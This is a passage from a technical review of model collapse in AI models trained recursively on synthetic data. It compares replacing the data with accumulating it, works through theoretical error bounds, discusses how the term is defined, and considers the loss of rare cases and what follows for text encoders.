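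### Replacing data or adding to it

In that experiment, each round's generated data replaced most or all of the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, in which each new model trains on the original data and all the generated data from earlier rounds. The team trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. In the last column, generated text replaced the old data but matched the accumulated set in size.

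| Model and setting | First model | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Fourth, replaced by a larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Same, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – |
| Same, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Same, a fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

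Replacing the data raised the loss in every setting, most at a low sampling temperature. Accumulating it lowered the loss slightly, but the fourth model also trained on four times as much text, so this improvement doesn't show that the generated stories were useful in themselves. With a fifth of the stories, one pass over the real set and three generated sets gave a loss of 2.28, while three passes over the real set alone gave 1.99, so repeating the original text worked better than adding generated text. In the patent study, repeating the 165 patents likewise gave most of the classifier's gain.

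GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so even the "real" data came from LLMs. The experiment isolates the effect of repetition and can't show how LLM text differs from human text.

Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Each round fits a model with $d$ inputs to $T$ examples, then uses it to generate new labels with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds, the expected squared error, beyond the noise in the test labels, is

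$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The formula for replacing data comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the one for accumulation. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first fraction is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 with replacement, but it never exceeds 0.165 with accumulation. With accumulation, the labels from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the data when they arrive, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. If each round instead uses a fully synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the sum becomes $\sum 1/i$, which grows slowly but without limit, and the error after 100 rounds is 0.52.

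In this model, the generated labels are wrong only because of random noise, which averages out. An LLM that always writes reviews in the same polished style makes the same error each time, and averaging doesn't remove it.

Accumulation doesn't always stop the decline either. In a test with generated photographs of faces, the error still rose from round to round, though much more slowly than with replacement. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. In another of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests, with models that generate the shapes of molecules, replacing the data did most of its harm in the first round of synthetic training, and later rounds added little.

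### When a small synthetic share stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixtures. They studied a linear model trained on $n$ examples, of which a share $p$ is synthetic. When $n$ is much larger than the number of inputs $d$, the error on real data is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the real and synthetic rules' predictions. The second term is the same kind of floor that Li and Zou avoid by training on the synthetic data first.

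Suppose there are 100 inputs, the noise variance is 1, $c^2$ is 0.5 and a tenth of the data is synthetic. The floor on the error is then 0.005. With 20,000 examples, the total error is 0.01, and using a hundred times as many only about halves it. Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1% of synthetic data can stop progress. But in this example, a 1% share gives a floor of 0.00005, and the error from noise doesn't fall to that level until there are 2 million examples.

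The result depends on strong assumptions. The two data sources differ only in their labels, as in Li and Zou's model. The synthetic labeling rule stays equally wrong, and the synthetic share stays constant, however much data the developer collects. The best weight for the synthetic data approaches zero as the amount of data grows, as in the averaging example.

In tests on handwritten digits, performance leveled off as the theory predicts. A test on language models was less conclusive. Adding synthetic stories slowed improvement, and the researchers expected performance to level off eventually.

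### One term for several failures

Dohmatob and colleagues' main result concerns a single round of training on a mixture. They call it collapse because more data stops helping, while Shumailov and colleagues use the word for a decline over generations. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or unlimited growth over repeated rounds. Four concern the distribution of the generated data, which may lose its variance, lose or merge whole groups, lose its rare cases, or include things unlike any real example. The last is a change in how fast models improve with more data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

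Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define model collapse differently. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The researchers who ran it counted any rise in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so they took the same result as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

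Two definitions of model collapse can also describe different behavior in the same model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies repeated estimates of a normal distribution's variance when its mean is known. The estimated variance almost certainly approaches zero, yet its expected squared error grows without limit. With 100 values per round, this error reaches 6.2 times the square of the true variance after 100 rounds. An estimate stuck at zero would have an error equal to that square, and the rest comes from rare runs in which the estimated variance becomes very large.

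If the "any rise" definition of model collapse also covered encoders, it would include the patent encoder, which did worse after training on synthetic pairs than on real ones. The definition that requires growth without limit can't apply to a single round of training. Calling the patent result model collapse would therefore suggest progressive worsening that nobody observed.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers don't discard earlier data after training each model. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much. Their forecast depends on their own judgement of which experiments are realistic, and two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also co-wrote the accumulation study. The forecast is also about pretraining large models on web data, whereas developers do fine-tune encoders on synthetic text alone. The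 assumption they reject for pretraining, that models train without the earlier data, can therefore be realistic for one round of encoder training.

### How much data prevents collapse?

Without any new real data, a developer can slow the loop by generating more data in each round. For repeated estimates of a mean, Xu and colleagues show that the final squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{c_t}\Big)$$

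where $n$ is the number of real values, with a variance of 1, and $c_t n$ is the number generated in round $t$. If every round is the same size, the sum is infinite. It is still infinite if the size grows in proportion to $t$. Growth in proportion to $t^{1+s}$ is enough for any positive $s$, and doubling the size each round gives a final error of $2/n$, only twice that of the real data alone. If the estimates are substantially biased, the dataset has to grow even faster. More samples reproduce the current model more exactly, but they can't bring back what it has already lost.

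A November 2026 result concerns data from the web, where real and generated examples arrive mixed and unlabelled. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, again study a normal distribution, with all the earlier data kept. If $r_t$ is the share of real data in round $t$'s new batch and $w_t$ is the batch's share of all the data so far, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

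$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t=\infty$$

With batches of equal size, $w_t$ falls roughly as $1/t$, so any constant share of real data is enough, even 1%. The share may also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly, for example as $1/\log t$ but not as $1/\sqrt t$.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. The error of the mean falls at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, but more slowly if more than half is. With 90% generated data, the squared error falls roughly as $t^{-0.2}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

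Turgeman and Tirer also prove that accumulation largely protects the variance, whatever the share of generated data. If the process starts with 100 real values, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true variance, compared with 37% in the earlier calculation, which replaced 100 values each round.

This result seems to conflict with the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found, and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that studies of mixtures have produced both kinds of result. The two theories differ in where the synthetic data comes from. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the current model generates it, so the data improves as the model does. In Dohmatob and colleagues' set-up, it comes from a source with a constant error. An encoder trained on text from a finished LLM fits the second set-up, because nothing the encoder learns improves the LLM's writing.

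Averages can still hide the loss of rare cases. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20%. Each round used 72 real images and 56 slightly perturbed generated ones. By the end, a classifier still labelled over a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, or 82% when the generated images weren't perturbed. Some T-shirts had drifted into the bag category, and real-looking bags had moved away from its centre. A synthetic text collection could similarly have the right number of texts per label but few typical examples of a rare one.

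They also used measurements of single rounds to forecast the outcome of six rounds. On four image tests, they forecast how often a run would lose over half its typical bags, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. The method failed for one of ten generators tested on simpler data, because its errors built up over the rounds in a way that didn't show up in single rounds.

Most proposed remedies change the training data. Xie and Hu's review covers keeping real data in every round, accumulating earlier data and using watermarks to filter out generated text. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) adds models that check generated samples and expert rules that correct them. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, error stays bounded even when models train only on synthetic data, provided the dataset grows fast enough. Xie and Hu describe collapse as inevitable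 under such training, which is too strong if collapse means unlimited error.

### What applies to an encoder?

Rare cases can disappear from the training data after a single round of generation. Suppose one real patent in 5,000 describes a certain device, but an LLM writes about it only once in 100,000 texts. A sample of 25,000 real patents would contain about five examples, while a synthetic set of the same size would have a 78% chance of containing none. If it has none, the encoder isn't trained to separate that device from similar ones, though it may still embed the device reasonably well because of its pretraining.

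Such gaps could be worse if the LLM had itself been trained on earlier LLMs' output. If it had lost rare content as a result, the encoder's training text would lack that content too. The LLM's collapse would then affect the encoder after only one round of training.

Developers can also create a loop by repeatedly using an encoder to choose training data, for example to find hard negatives or discard queries that it ranks badly. The encoder's errors could then influence the next round of training. But it would be selecting existing texts, which theories about training on generated data don't cover. A fall in effective rank isn't necessarily a sign of model collapse either, because narrow human text might also cause it.

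The face-image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues gives some direct evidence about encoders trained repeatedly on generated data. It used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder turns an image into a vector and a decoder turns the vector back into an image. To generate a new face, the decoder starts from a random vector. When generated faces replaced the training data in each round, the model eventually produced only one kind of face and couldn't reconstruct photographs of any other. When each round added generated faces to the existing data instead, the model stopped generating details such as glasses but still accurately reconstructed the glasses and hats in real test photographs.

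An encoder can therefore keep representing a feature that its generator no longer produces, at least while the original data remains in the training set. But the evidence consists of sample reconstructions of faces, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that similar inputs get similar vectors, which is the important property for text embeddings.
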